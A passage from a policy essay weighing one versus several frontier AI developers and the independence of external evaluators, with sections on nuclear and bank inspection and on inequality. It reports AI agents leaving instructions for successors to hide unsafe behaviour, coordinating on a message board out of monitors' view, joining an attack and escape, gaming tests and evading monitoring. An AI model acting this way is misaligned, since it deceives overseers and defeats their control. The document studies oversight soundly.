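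Theft might also be less likely with a single project. If thieves copy a misaligned model, shutting down the original won't stop the copy. Suppose five developers have models that are about equally dangerous, and a foreign intelligence service has an independent 10% chance of stealing each one. Its chance of stealing at least one is 41%. A single project would attract more determined attacks, but even if they raised the chance of theft to 30%, it would still be safer than five developers.

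Above all, one party could order a halt. In the earlier example, a developer's threshold for stopping fell from 10% to 1% if its rival was sure to stop too. A world monopoly has no rival, so it would always have the lower threshold. A national monopoly would still have foreign rivals, so its threshold would fall less.

Several governments could share the monopoly, as William MacAskill proposes in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. The project's founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training elsewhere, which would let the project slow down when systems became dangerous. Even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be very valuable.

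The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most matters alone. But releasing a model would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding members, so any four founders could block a release. The data centres would have kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. Each founder would hold only part of the encrypted weights, which should make it harder for one government to take the model for itself.

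These arrangements would let more than one government stop a system, while leaving only one project to watch. They would also let a nervous or hostile government interrupt a system that hospitals depend on. The switches would control only the project's own data centres, so if a misaligned system had already copied itself elsewhere, the founders would have to find the copies before they could stop them.

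### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Davidson ask whether the United States and its allies should combine their attempts to build AGI. They think the answer is very unclear, but their best guess is that a single project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate too much power.

Combining frontier AI developers into a single project may do less to reduce racing and improve security than it first appears. Regulation could reduce racing between companies without merging them, and teams within one project might still race each other. Governments could provide or require strong security for several developers, and a large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced.

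Combining American computing power in one project might increase the United States' lead over China and give it time to slow down later. But China might respond by speeding up, combining its own projects or trying harder to steal the model. American leaders might also find it harder to justify a pause if they had created the project to beat China. Hadshar and Davidson expect the race between the two countries to intensify.

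They acknowledge that this could be wrong if China lacks the chips to speed up, and evidence since then makes that more plausible. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But smuggling may have supplied about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025, and Chinese developers have copied American methods within months. These developers could probably continue to compete, but may have less room to accelerate than the two researchers feared.

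The researchers' case against a single project mainly concerns misuse rather than accidents. They worry that a small group would use the project to seize permanent power. They think a single project could raise or lower the risk that misaligned AI takes control, and would probably not lower it by much. They put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and note that many others put it higher. Someone who thinks misalignment is much more likely could accept most of their reasoning and still prefer a single project, because a coup is a smaller worry if nobody can control the AI.

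Forethought's later proposal for a shared monopoly tentatively concludes instead that an international project is the best feasible option. But its author has since become more hesitant. He now gives more weight to the possibility that AI will improve itself less explosively, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment. Both would make a monopoly less necessary. He also worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power.

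Hadshar and Davidson believe that how well AI projects are designed matters more than how many there are. An accountable single project could be better than five poorly regulated companies, and five well-regulated companies could be better than a secretive monopoly. Both good outcomes depend on the American government doing its job well. If it is too weak or careless to regulate five companies, it will probably also run a single project badly.

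### Comparing developers and checks

A simple calculation shows how much outside checks could matter. Each check, whether by the developer's own staff or by outsiders, catches half of the dangerous systems that reach it. A monopoly has a 2% chance of building a dangerous system. Five racing developers are less careful, so each has a 3% chance. If n developers each have a risk p and each system goes through k independent checks, the chance that at least one dangerous system gets through is

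1 − (1 − p × 0.5ᵏ)ⁿ

With one check, each of the five developers has a 1.5% chance of letting a dangerous system through. The chance that none of them does is 0.985⁵, or about 92.7%, so the chance that at least one does is about 7.3%.

| Developers | Checks on each system | Chance that a dangerous system gets through |
|---|---|---|
| One | Internal only | 1.0% |
| Five | Internal only | 7.3% |
| Five | Internal and two outside | 1.9% |
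| Five | Internal and three outside | 0.9% |
| One | Internal and three outside | 0.1% |

Without outside checks, a monopoly is much safer than five developers. With three outside checks on each developer, the five together are slightly safer than a monopoly that only checks itself, but a monopoly with the same outside checks is safer still. The comparison uses invented figures and assumes that a failure would be equally harmful in each case, although a monopoly's system might be more powerful and harder for others to resist.

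Five developers carry more total risk than one mainly because they make more attempts. Even if each of the five were as careful as the monopoly, with a 2% risk each, the total risk with one check would be 4.9%. But real developers use similar training methods, so their systems may go wrong together. If either all five systems were dangerous or none were, the total risk with one check would be 2.9% instead of 7.3%.

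Outside checks help less when they resemble the developer's own. If outside evaluators use the same tests as the developer's staff and miss exactly the same systems, three outside checks add nothing, and the risk for five developers stays at 7.3%. If every check misses the same one in ten dangerous systems, but each still catches half overall, five developers with three outside checks have a 2.0% risk, twice that of a monopoly that only checks itself. Competition therefore improves the capacity to stop misaligned AI only if it produces evaluators who look for problems in different ways and have enough access to find them.

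The safest arrangement in the table may also be the hardest to maintain. Hadshar and Davidson point out that checks on a single project would depend on policy rather than on the need to compete, so its leaders could more easily abandon them. The project's internal check might then get worse too, because engineers could be afraid to report problems to the only employer in their field. If the outside checks were gone and the internal check caught one dangerous system in five instead of one in two, the monopoly's risk would be 1.6%, about 13 times its risk with outside checks.

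## The loss of independent external evaluation

In the calculation above, outside checks greatly reduce the risk, but this holds only if the evaluators are free to find and report problems. A developer can invite outsiders into its offices and still decide which systems they see, which staff they meet and which findings they publish. The public may then learn little from the evaluation that the developer would not have disclosed anyway.

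### Five tests of independence

In an external evaluation, people outside the developer examine an AI system and the developer's practices. The evaluation's independence depends on who picks the evaluator, who pays, what access the evaluator gets, who controls publication, and whether a finding can stop anything.

A house survey shows why each of these matters. If the seller picks the surveyor, the seller can look for a lenient one. If the seller pays, the surveyor may understate the house's faults in the hope of more work. If the cellar is locked, the surveyor may miss damp walls. If the seller can edit the report, the buyer may never hear about the damp. If the buyer has already signed the contract, the report comes too late to affect the purchase.

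Few inspections in any field pass all five tests. Companies choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, yet investors still rely on the results, partly because auditors can see the records and may lose their licences if they approve false accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar arrangements for AI, including standard terms that would stop companies shopping around for a favourable auditor and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors.

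Brundage and colleagues also grade audits on four levels of assurance. They consider the lowest level the best of current practice and think the top two are not yet feasible. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out any significant deception. Even a fully independent evaluator therefore could not promise today that a developer had hidden nothing.

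### What outsiders catch

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of the monitoring that Anthropic uses on its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems and reports that it found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR lists a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, published in October, which also found new vulnerabilities.

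An outsider's reputation depends on finding vulnerabilities, whereas a company engineer who finds one in a monitor makes work for colleagues and may delay a product. By March, Anthropic had not found the vulnerabilities that outsiders found in the two exercises, although it had better access than any of them. It might have found them by giving one of its own engineers three weeks and the same instructions, so the exercises do not show that outsiders are more skilled.

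Outsiders can also compare developers. If a company's monitors miss 10% of staged attacks, its own staff may think this is as good as monitoring gets, but an evaluator who has seen another company's monitors miss only 2% knows that better monitoring is possible. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Developers can do some of this for each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, according to OpenAI.

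### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Most external evaluation has taken place shortly before release and through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model and receive its answers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three objections to this. A misaligned model may do harm inside the company long before release, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of the model, and evaluators cannot see these through an API. Finally, the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

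Suppose a model spends 20 weeks in training and six weeks in internal use, and outsiders test it during the last two weeks. Their testing starts after 24 of the 26 weeks in which the model could have done damage inside the company.

Testing only the final version can also miss how the model came to behave well. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes OpenAI's published finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. If a developer trains such behaviour away, the finished model may have lost the tendency or may only have learned to conceal it better. Evaluators who can run earlier versions and read the training records have some chance of telling which.

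METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. OpenAI had given METR API access to the final model and to a version without the usual guardrails, along with the model's unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). The next day, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged agents in the company's hacking test, and in July copies of the same model joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had a message board that METR could not have seen through the API.

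Seeing the evidence would not have been enough, however. OpenAI's own staff had the access that METR lacked and still misjudged the signs in May and June. An evaluator inside the company would have had to look at the right test in the right week and then persuade someone to act. The argument for closer access is that it gives a second group a chance to notice signs that the first has dismissed.

### Choosing and paying evaluators

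An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI developer with nearly the same access as an employee. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators, and by November both had chosen some. Anthropic chose the research organisation METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the AI business Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns. OpenAI also chose METR, along with the research organisations Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

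Both companies chose their evaluators themselves and could have picked ones they expected to be gentle, but neither seems to have done so. METR had already published unwelcome findings about both companies. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, criticizes OpenAI's terms but calls all four of its assessors good picks. OpenAI also approves the individual evaluators, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A developer needs some power of this kind because a dishonest evaluator could steal a model, but the developer could also use it to keep out a persistent critic.

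Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and a place to work. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which makes it easier for METR to refuse poor terms. Goodfire's independence is less clear. It develops tools for reading what happens inside a model, and according to ITPro, OpenAI describes its own researchers as the "primary audience" for the work. This looks to thezvi more like contract work than an outside assessment. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence.

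Laws that require outside audits may still leave developers to choose and pay their auditors. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance, so the developer still hires the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest a separate body that would supervise auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, so that being lenient would also carry a risk for the auditor.

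### Access at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR has the broadest access that either company has announced. In October, Anthropic said that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, which is the design of its neural network. Some ways of looking for hidden goals inside a model depend on knowing that design.

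Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for external evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can publicly dispute. METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, though Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after its current review.

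OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce will have six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misalignment in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

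| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | One narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve the report |
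| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Agreed questions, models and periods; staff selected by OpenAI | Redactions; restrictions on using what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models and selected tests | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, noted that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

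If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The people who approve contacts may not know which employees have relevant information. For example, the leaders who dealt with the July escape had not heard about the agents' messages in May, so they could not have sent an evaluator to the team that saw them. A worried engineer might also keep quiet if the company would find out that they had approached an evaluator.

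OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees before the announcement. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the intrusion. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. His description of the access agrees with Transluce's, though as a dismissed employee he may be too quick to assume bad motives. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information during outside work on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, the remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

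OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The parties also plan for Transluce to return in early 2027 with broader access. No law required OpenAI to admit any of the four assessors, and a limited first attempt is more useful than none. But Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, points out that OpenAI gives each assessor different terms and has the final say over much of what they investigate.

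METR had asked for more in October, when it proposed that developers let outsiders interview staff privately and publish assessments promptly, with any redactions and limits on access disclosed. It wrote that outsiders studying unreleased models should ideally have access to code, including training code, and computers comparable to that of "an employee studying similar questions". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work there would be narrower than this proposal.

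Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar standard. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do comparable work, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing any further request. Assessments would also run continuously, because a monitor that works in December may not cover the agents a company starts using in January. METR's position at Anthropic is fairly close to this. The pilots at OpenAI are more like a series of separate inspections, and thezvi observes that none of them checks whether the company keeps its own safety promises.

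### The dispute over publication

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, both companies privately wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened.

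Anthropic replied that this account did not apply to all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It acknowledged that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports and said it usually just redacted confidential information. One existing contract that Reuters saw could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. METR disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

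The companies have reason to want some control over evaluators, who could take knowledge of how a model works to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. But an engineer is unlikely to criticise the company to an evaluator while a colleague is listening. The ban would also make it harder for evaluators to compare developers. Charnock and colleagues suggest less damaging precautions, such as keeping evaluators away from unrelated projects and limiting what they can take out of the building.

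Suppose one model in five has a serious fault, and evaluators find the fault in 80% of faulty models and never report one that isn't there. If they publish everything, a model with a clean report has about a 5% chance of a fault, down from 20%. If the developer has editorial control and secretly deletes every fault they find, all reports are clean and the chance remains 20%, so the report is useless to the public however good the evaluators' work was.

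Letting evaluators disclose that a report was redacted solves only part of this problem. If the developer redacted only faults, every disclosed redaction would reveal a fault. But if it also redacts trade secrets from half of the reports that found no fault, there is only a 31% chance that a redacted report found one. Readers therefore need to know whether the missing passage affected the conclusions. Anthropic lets METR question redactions in public, and OpenAI lets Transluce and Apollo explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

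An evaluator can also vouch for passages that the public cannot read. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw five passages missing from the public version, as well as a draft of the company's internal review, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Readers therefore did not have to rely on Anthropic's word alone, though they still had to trust METR.

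Two of OpenAI's restrictions are harder to justify. First, Transluce cannot publish any result about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although most of the agents in the July attack were copies of an unreleased model. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but other companies will not be able to learn from them. Second, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish admissions that only an employee could make. Apollo may still announce that OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

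Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's published principles also give a developer time to fix problems before an evaluator reveals them. Security researchers often allow the same time for software flaws, because publishing an unfixed flaw invites people to exploit it. If there is a deadline, the public only has to wait for the finding, but without one a developer could keep it secret by never finishing the repair.

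Even an evaluator with every formal right may hold back. METR and Redwood Research told Reuters that they had changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack in response to OpenAI's comments, but that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They added that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, said evaluators have privileged access and know that it "comes at a cost". More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for protection from retaliation and control over findings.

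### After a bad finding

The public terms of these arrangements do not appear to let any evaluator halt a training run or delay a release. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, but this procedure covers access, redactions and similar conditions. The committee must still decide how to respond to a worrying report. The White House Accord that Trump and the AI companies signed in September includes independent evaluation among its four measures but does not specify how to carry it out.

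If evaluators had a veto, a group of six people could stop a project worth billions of dollars without answering to voters, and competitors might pressure them to do so. Charnock and colleagues instead recommend that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board and, as the practice develops, to a government body if the company's own procedures fail. The company would also have to publish which recommendations it accepted and report on its progress.

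A developer could go further and decide in advance which findings would make it stop. It might promise to suspend internal use of a model if evaluators showed that the model's agents could switch off their own monitoring. The evaluators would then only need to establish whether the agents could do this, because the company would have decided how to respond before it had a launch date to protect.

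### From several firms to one state

All five tests become harder to pass as fewer organisations control frontier AI. The table compares a world of several developers with one where a single firm or state has a monopoly.

| Test | Several firms | One firm | One state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluator? | Each firm, though others may hire those it rejects | The only firm, unless the law says otherwise | Officials who grant security clearances |
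| Who pays? | Developers, donors or governments | A single developer, donors or the government | Mostly the government |
| What access? | Firms may compete to look open | No competitor to match | Only cleared people, for approved purposes |
| Who controls publication? | Contracts with each firm | A contract with the only firm | Secrecy laws |
| Can a finding stop anything? | Regulators can act and customers can switch | Regulators can act | The government must stop itself |

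Evaluators risk more by being honest when there are fewer developers to work with. An evaluator that works equally with five developers loses a fifth of its work if one ends the relationship after a harsh report. If only one developer exists, the evaluator loses all its work, and its staff can no longer practise the skill they have spent years acquiring. Several developers could have the same effect if they all shut out an evaluator that had offended one of them. METR and Redwood already worried about how other developers would react to what they wrote about OpenAI.

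Under a monopoly, outside evaluators' access would depend on the developer's goodwill. OpenAI promised embedded evaluators after Anthropic had done so, and critics can now compare METR's terms at Anthropic with the weaker ones at OpenAI. If only one developer remained, it could limit evaluators to a two-day visit, and critics would have no competitor offering more access to point to.

Without competitors, evaluators also lose a way to judge what they find. Suppose the only developer's agents try to evade monitoring in three of every thousand long tasks. Evaluators would have no other frontier system to show whether better training could have cut that rate to one in a million. They could compare the model with its predecessors or with older public models, but if the developer has always used the same flawed method, all its models would share the flaw.

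A monopoly does remove one obstacle to external evaluation. A firm without rivals has less reason to fear that evaluators will give away its trade secrets, which was Anthropic and OpenAI's main reason for wanting control. It could therefore be more open than either of them. But it would also gain less from openness, because customers who distrusted it could not go elsewhere, so a regulator would probably have to require it.

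If a state runs the only project, classification can block most of the independent evaluation that a regulator might secure at a private firm. Officials decide which evaluators get a clearance and can take it away. Evaluators may go to prison for publishing classified findings, a harsher penalty than the lawsuit they may face for breaking a contract with a company. Foreign rivals also give the government a reason for secrecy that a private monopoly would lack. Evaluators who find that the model is dangerous report this to the same government that wants to use it.

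One part of a government can sometimes scrutinize another, however. In 2026, Congress's auditors examined the Pentagon's AI safeguards and published embarrassing results. They could do this because they answer to the legislature rather than the Defense Secretary. Where a legislature or court has that kind of power, a state project could have a real outside check.

### Government testing behind closed doors

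Private companies still control frontier AI, but governments already do some of the testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary work with two government bodies, one American and one British. Having both is useful in the same way as having several developers, because each can look for what the other missed and neither government can suppress the other's findings.

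This arrangement is fragile because a developer can withdraw from it. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute in September 2026, which led people in Britain to fear that only Washington would review frontier AI. Anthropic was expanding METR's access at about the same time, so it had not rejected all outside evaluation. But METR is also American, and its work at Anthropic would not reassure a foreign government that wanted to examine the model for itself.

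The Trump administration had also declined to publish its framework for AI security. Organisations from the left and the right jointly asked it to do so, and warned that it would probably lose the public's trust without accountability. If a government announces that a model has passed a secret test, outsiders cannot tell whether the test covered misalignment or only misuse, such as helping people to build weapons.

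It is reasonable to keep some details of AI tests secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to answer them, and a description of how a model breaks into computers might help criminals. But a government could keep the test itself secret and still publish which dangers it tests for, what result would delay a release, and how many models have failed.

Rules about nationality can also shut out evaluators. In June 2026, a suspension stopped foreign nationals from using Anthropic models. A rule like this applies to foreign evaluators as well as foreign customers unless it exempts them. It could exclude a whole institute in another country, or the noncitizens on a team in the United States. A government that wanted to protect its models from foreign spies without losing foreign evaluators would need to write the exemption before imposing the rule, because an interrupted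 evaluation may have to start again.

### Inspectors in banks and nuclear plants

Government inspectors with security clearances might be able to replace independent evaluators. They could have legal authority and see secrets that no company would show a charity. Charnock and colleagues point out that nuclear plants and banks already have on-site inspectors.

American nuclear inspectors have powers that AI evaluators lack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at each working power plant, and the operator cannot choose them. Its rules give inspectors the same immediate access as regular plant employees and forbid staff to warn each other that an inspector has arrived. Operators pay fees towards the commission's budget but cannot withhold them after an unwelcome report. The commission publishes most of its safety findings and can order a plant to shut down.

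The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's powers did not prevent a near-disaster at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2001, workers at a plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the tubes that pass through a reactor's lid. The commission asked similar plants to check for cracks by the end of the year, and drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse when its owner wanted to wait. It then let the plant run until February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Inspectors at the plant had missed the damage. The commission's inspector general later concluded that the commission's wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced its decision to allow the delay.

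The inspectors had good access, and the commission had the power to stop the plant but hesitated to do so. The decisive clue came from another company's plant, and a monopoly on AI would remove that kind of comparison.

Bank examiners have similar access but work mostly in secret. They can question the officers of a national bank under oath, but the public does not see their reports, because news of a weakness might start a bank run. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Depositors and investors could not press the bank to fix the problems because they did not know about the warnings. AI inspectors who worked in secret would have the same weakness if their superiors were slow to respond.

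In both examples, a government inspects private companies. A state AI project would be more like the American nuclear weapons factories, which the Department of Energy owns. For decades the department largely supervised its own safety, much as the Soviet nuclear industry did before Chernobyl. In 1988 Congress created a separate safety board, whose staff have security clearances and can examine secret facilities. The board cannot order a shutdown, but it publishes recommendations, and the Energy Secretary has to answer them in public.

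In 2018, the department issued an order that narrowed the board's access to its facilities and staff. The board objected at public hearings, and the following year Congress passed a law that guaranteed it prompt and unfettered access. The cleared inspectors could defend their independence because they could complain in public and a legislature was willing to listen. Inspectors of a secret AI project who could report only to the officials in charge of it would have no comparable way to regain access.

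## Whether economic and political inequality weakens collective action

An AI evaluator whom a developer has shut out may need help from legislators and their voters, just as the nuclear weapons inspectors did when they turned to Congress. An engineer with a warning may need the same help. Inequality could make that help harder to get.

Unequal wealth within a country may lead people to distrust warnings about AI. If they think officials serve the rich, they may suspect that an order to shut down a popular AI system is a favour to a competitor. Unequal political influence may let developers block laws that would require inspections or shutdown tools. Unequal technical capacity between countries may leave a government unable to examine an AI system that affects it, such as the one behind the hacking of an Australian government website.

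These inequalities do not always occur together. Norway has fairly equal incomes but no frontier AI developer, while the United States has wide income gaps and most of the world's frontier AI. The evidence on them comes from laboratory games, oil-producing states and studies of democracy. None of it measures how well societies oversee AI, so applying it to misaligned AI is an inference.

### Games about a shared loss

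In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) put 240 students in Germany into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, each player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever money they had left. If it fell short, they had a 50% chance of losing all of that money.

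A computer chose the payments in the first three rounds. In equal groups it took €2 from every player each round. In unequal groups it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, which left the "poor" players with €28 each and the "rich" players with €40. In half the groups, players could also announce at two points in the game how much they planned to pay, although they did not have to keep their word.

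| Groups that reached the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal start | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The unequal groups did worse, but this is only weak evidence that inequality made the difference. Of the 20 equal groups, 12 succeeded, compared with 8 of the 20 unequal ones. If inequality had no effect, the equal groups would still come out ahead by at least this much about 17% of the time. The evidence that pledges help is somewhat stronger. With pledges, 13 of 20 groups succeeded, compared with 7 of 20 without them, and a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes another experiment in which communication helped, though it did not change the behaviour of committed free riders.

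The players' incentives help explain why inequality might matter. If all six paid €2 in each of the seven remaining rounds, the group would just reach its target. A rich player would then keep €26, compared with an average of €20 if nobody paid. A poor player would keep €14, the same as their average if nobody paid. Poor players therefore gained from cooperating only if the rich paid more than the poor did in those rounds.

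In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich did pay more, and by the end rich and poor players had each contributed about €20. In those that failed, the rich had paid only €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17. In the first round of free choice, rich players paid an average of €3.17 in the groups that would succeed and €2.06 in those that would fail. When Tavoni and colleagues asked afterwards whether the rich should have paid more, 90% of the poor players agreed but only 62% of the rich did.

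An agreement to slow down AI could run into the same dispute. A country with a large AI industry might propose that everyone stop at their current level, and a country without one might object that it would lose its chance to catch up. But the students knew exactly how much they had to pay and how likely the disaster was, while governments know neither about misaligned AI and may disagree about whether there is a danger at all.

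### When unequal resources help

Inequality can also make cooperation easier. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) studies a game in which players receive an income every round and decide how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply each contribution by the player's productivity and divide the pot equally. With two players and a productivity of 1.6, each dollar contributed returns 80 cents to each player, so the giver loses 20 cents. A selfish player will therefore contribute only to keep the partner contributing too.

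Full cooperation can last only if, for each player,

chance of another round × (partner's productivity × partner's income ÷ 2) ≥ (1 − own productivity ÷ 2) × own income

The left side is what the player would lose next round if the partner stopped giving. The right side is what the player gains now by keeping the money. With equal incomes of 50 and a productivity of 1.6, 40 times the chance of another round must be at least 10, so a 25% chance is enough. With incomes of 75 and 25, the richer player needs a 75% chance. With incomes of 90 and 10, even a guaranteed next round isn't enough, because the rich player gains more by keeping the money than they would lose if the poor player retaliated.

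The researchers tested five versions of the game online, and 203 pairs of players finished at least 20 rounds. The third column of the table follows from the condition above.

| Incomes | Productivities | Chance of another round needed | Rounds in which both gave everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 25% | 57% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 75% | 29% |
| 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 37% | 51% |
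| 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 23% | 58% |
| 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | Impossible | 16% |

Unequal incomes made full cooperation half as common when the players were equally productive. They did no harm when the more productive player was also the richer one, and those pairs earned the most in total. Cooperation was worst when the less productive player had most of the money. Many of the richer players in those pairs gave only as many tokens as their poorer partner, a third of what they could have given.

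In AI safety, productivity might mean how much protection someone can buy with a given sum. A rich developer whose engineers understand its models may be able to do more with $1 million than a small government could. If so, its wealth need not prevent cooperation, as long as others can still hurt it by refusing to cooperate. A developer so powerful that it needs nothing from governments, customers or competitors would be more like the player with 90% of the income. Hauser and colleagues also warn that a helpful amount of inequality is hard to find when nobody knows exactly how productive each person is.

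### Democratic erosion and trust

In *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, Rau and Stokes (2024) compared 92 democracies between 1995 and 2020. In 22 of them, elected leaders weakened the institutions that limited their power. The measure of erosion includes whether the legislature investigates the government, whether the government obeys the courts, and whether it harasses journalists. An engineer who wanted to expose a dangerous state AI project might need help from the legislature, the courts and journalists.

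More unequal democracies were more likely to be eroding. A democracy with Sweden's income distribution had a 4% predicted chance of eroding in any given year, compared with 8.4% for one like the United States and 31% for one like South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data. The pattern also appeared with wealth in place of income, and after adjusting for political polarisation.

These figures are correlations. Rau and Stokes also compared each country with itself over time and still found the pattern, so permanent differences between countries, such as geography, cannot explain all of it. But a financial crisis could both make a country more unequal and lead angry voters to elect a leader who attacks the courts. Rau and Stokes think erosion is unlikely to cause the inequality, and incomes in Bolivia and Ecuador became more equal while their presidents were weakening democracy. Schechtl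 (2025) calls the research on inequality and democratic erosion inconclusive, partly because most of it compares countries that differ in many other ways.

The link between inequality and trust is less certain. Rau and Stokes cite research on a 50-year decline in Americans' confidence in political institutions, which "may be traceable" to polarisation caused by growing income inequality and segregation. This explanation requires both that inequality increased polarisation and that polarisation reduced trust, and other changes over those 50 years could have contributed.

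Distrust could also either weaken or strengthen AI oversight. People who distrust their government may ignore its warning about an AI system, but people who distrust AI companies may be quicker to doubt a company's assurance that a system is safe. Often the public's opinion will not matter. For example, OpenAI could end its hacking test in July without persuading anyone outside the company. Public trust matters when a shutdown would interrupt something millions of people use, because a government may not keep the system off for long if voters think the danger is invented.

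### Political spending by AI companies and investors

Suppose a law requiring outside inspections would cost one developer $1 billion and give each of 300 million people protection worth $10. The law would be worth $3 billion to the public, three times its cost to the developer. But the developer would profit from spending hundreds of millions of dollars to defeat it, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon defending a benefit worth $10 to them.

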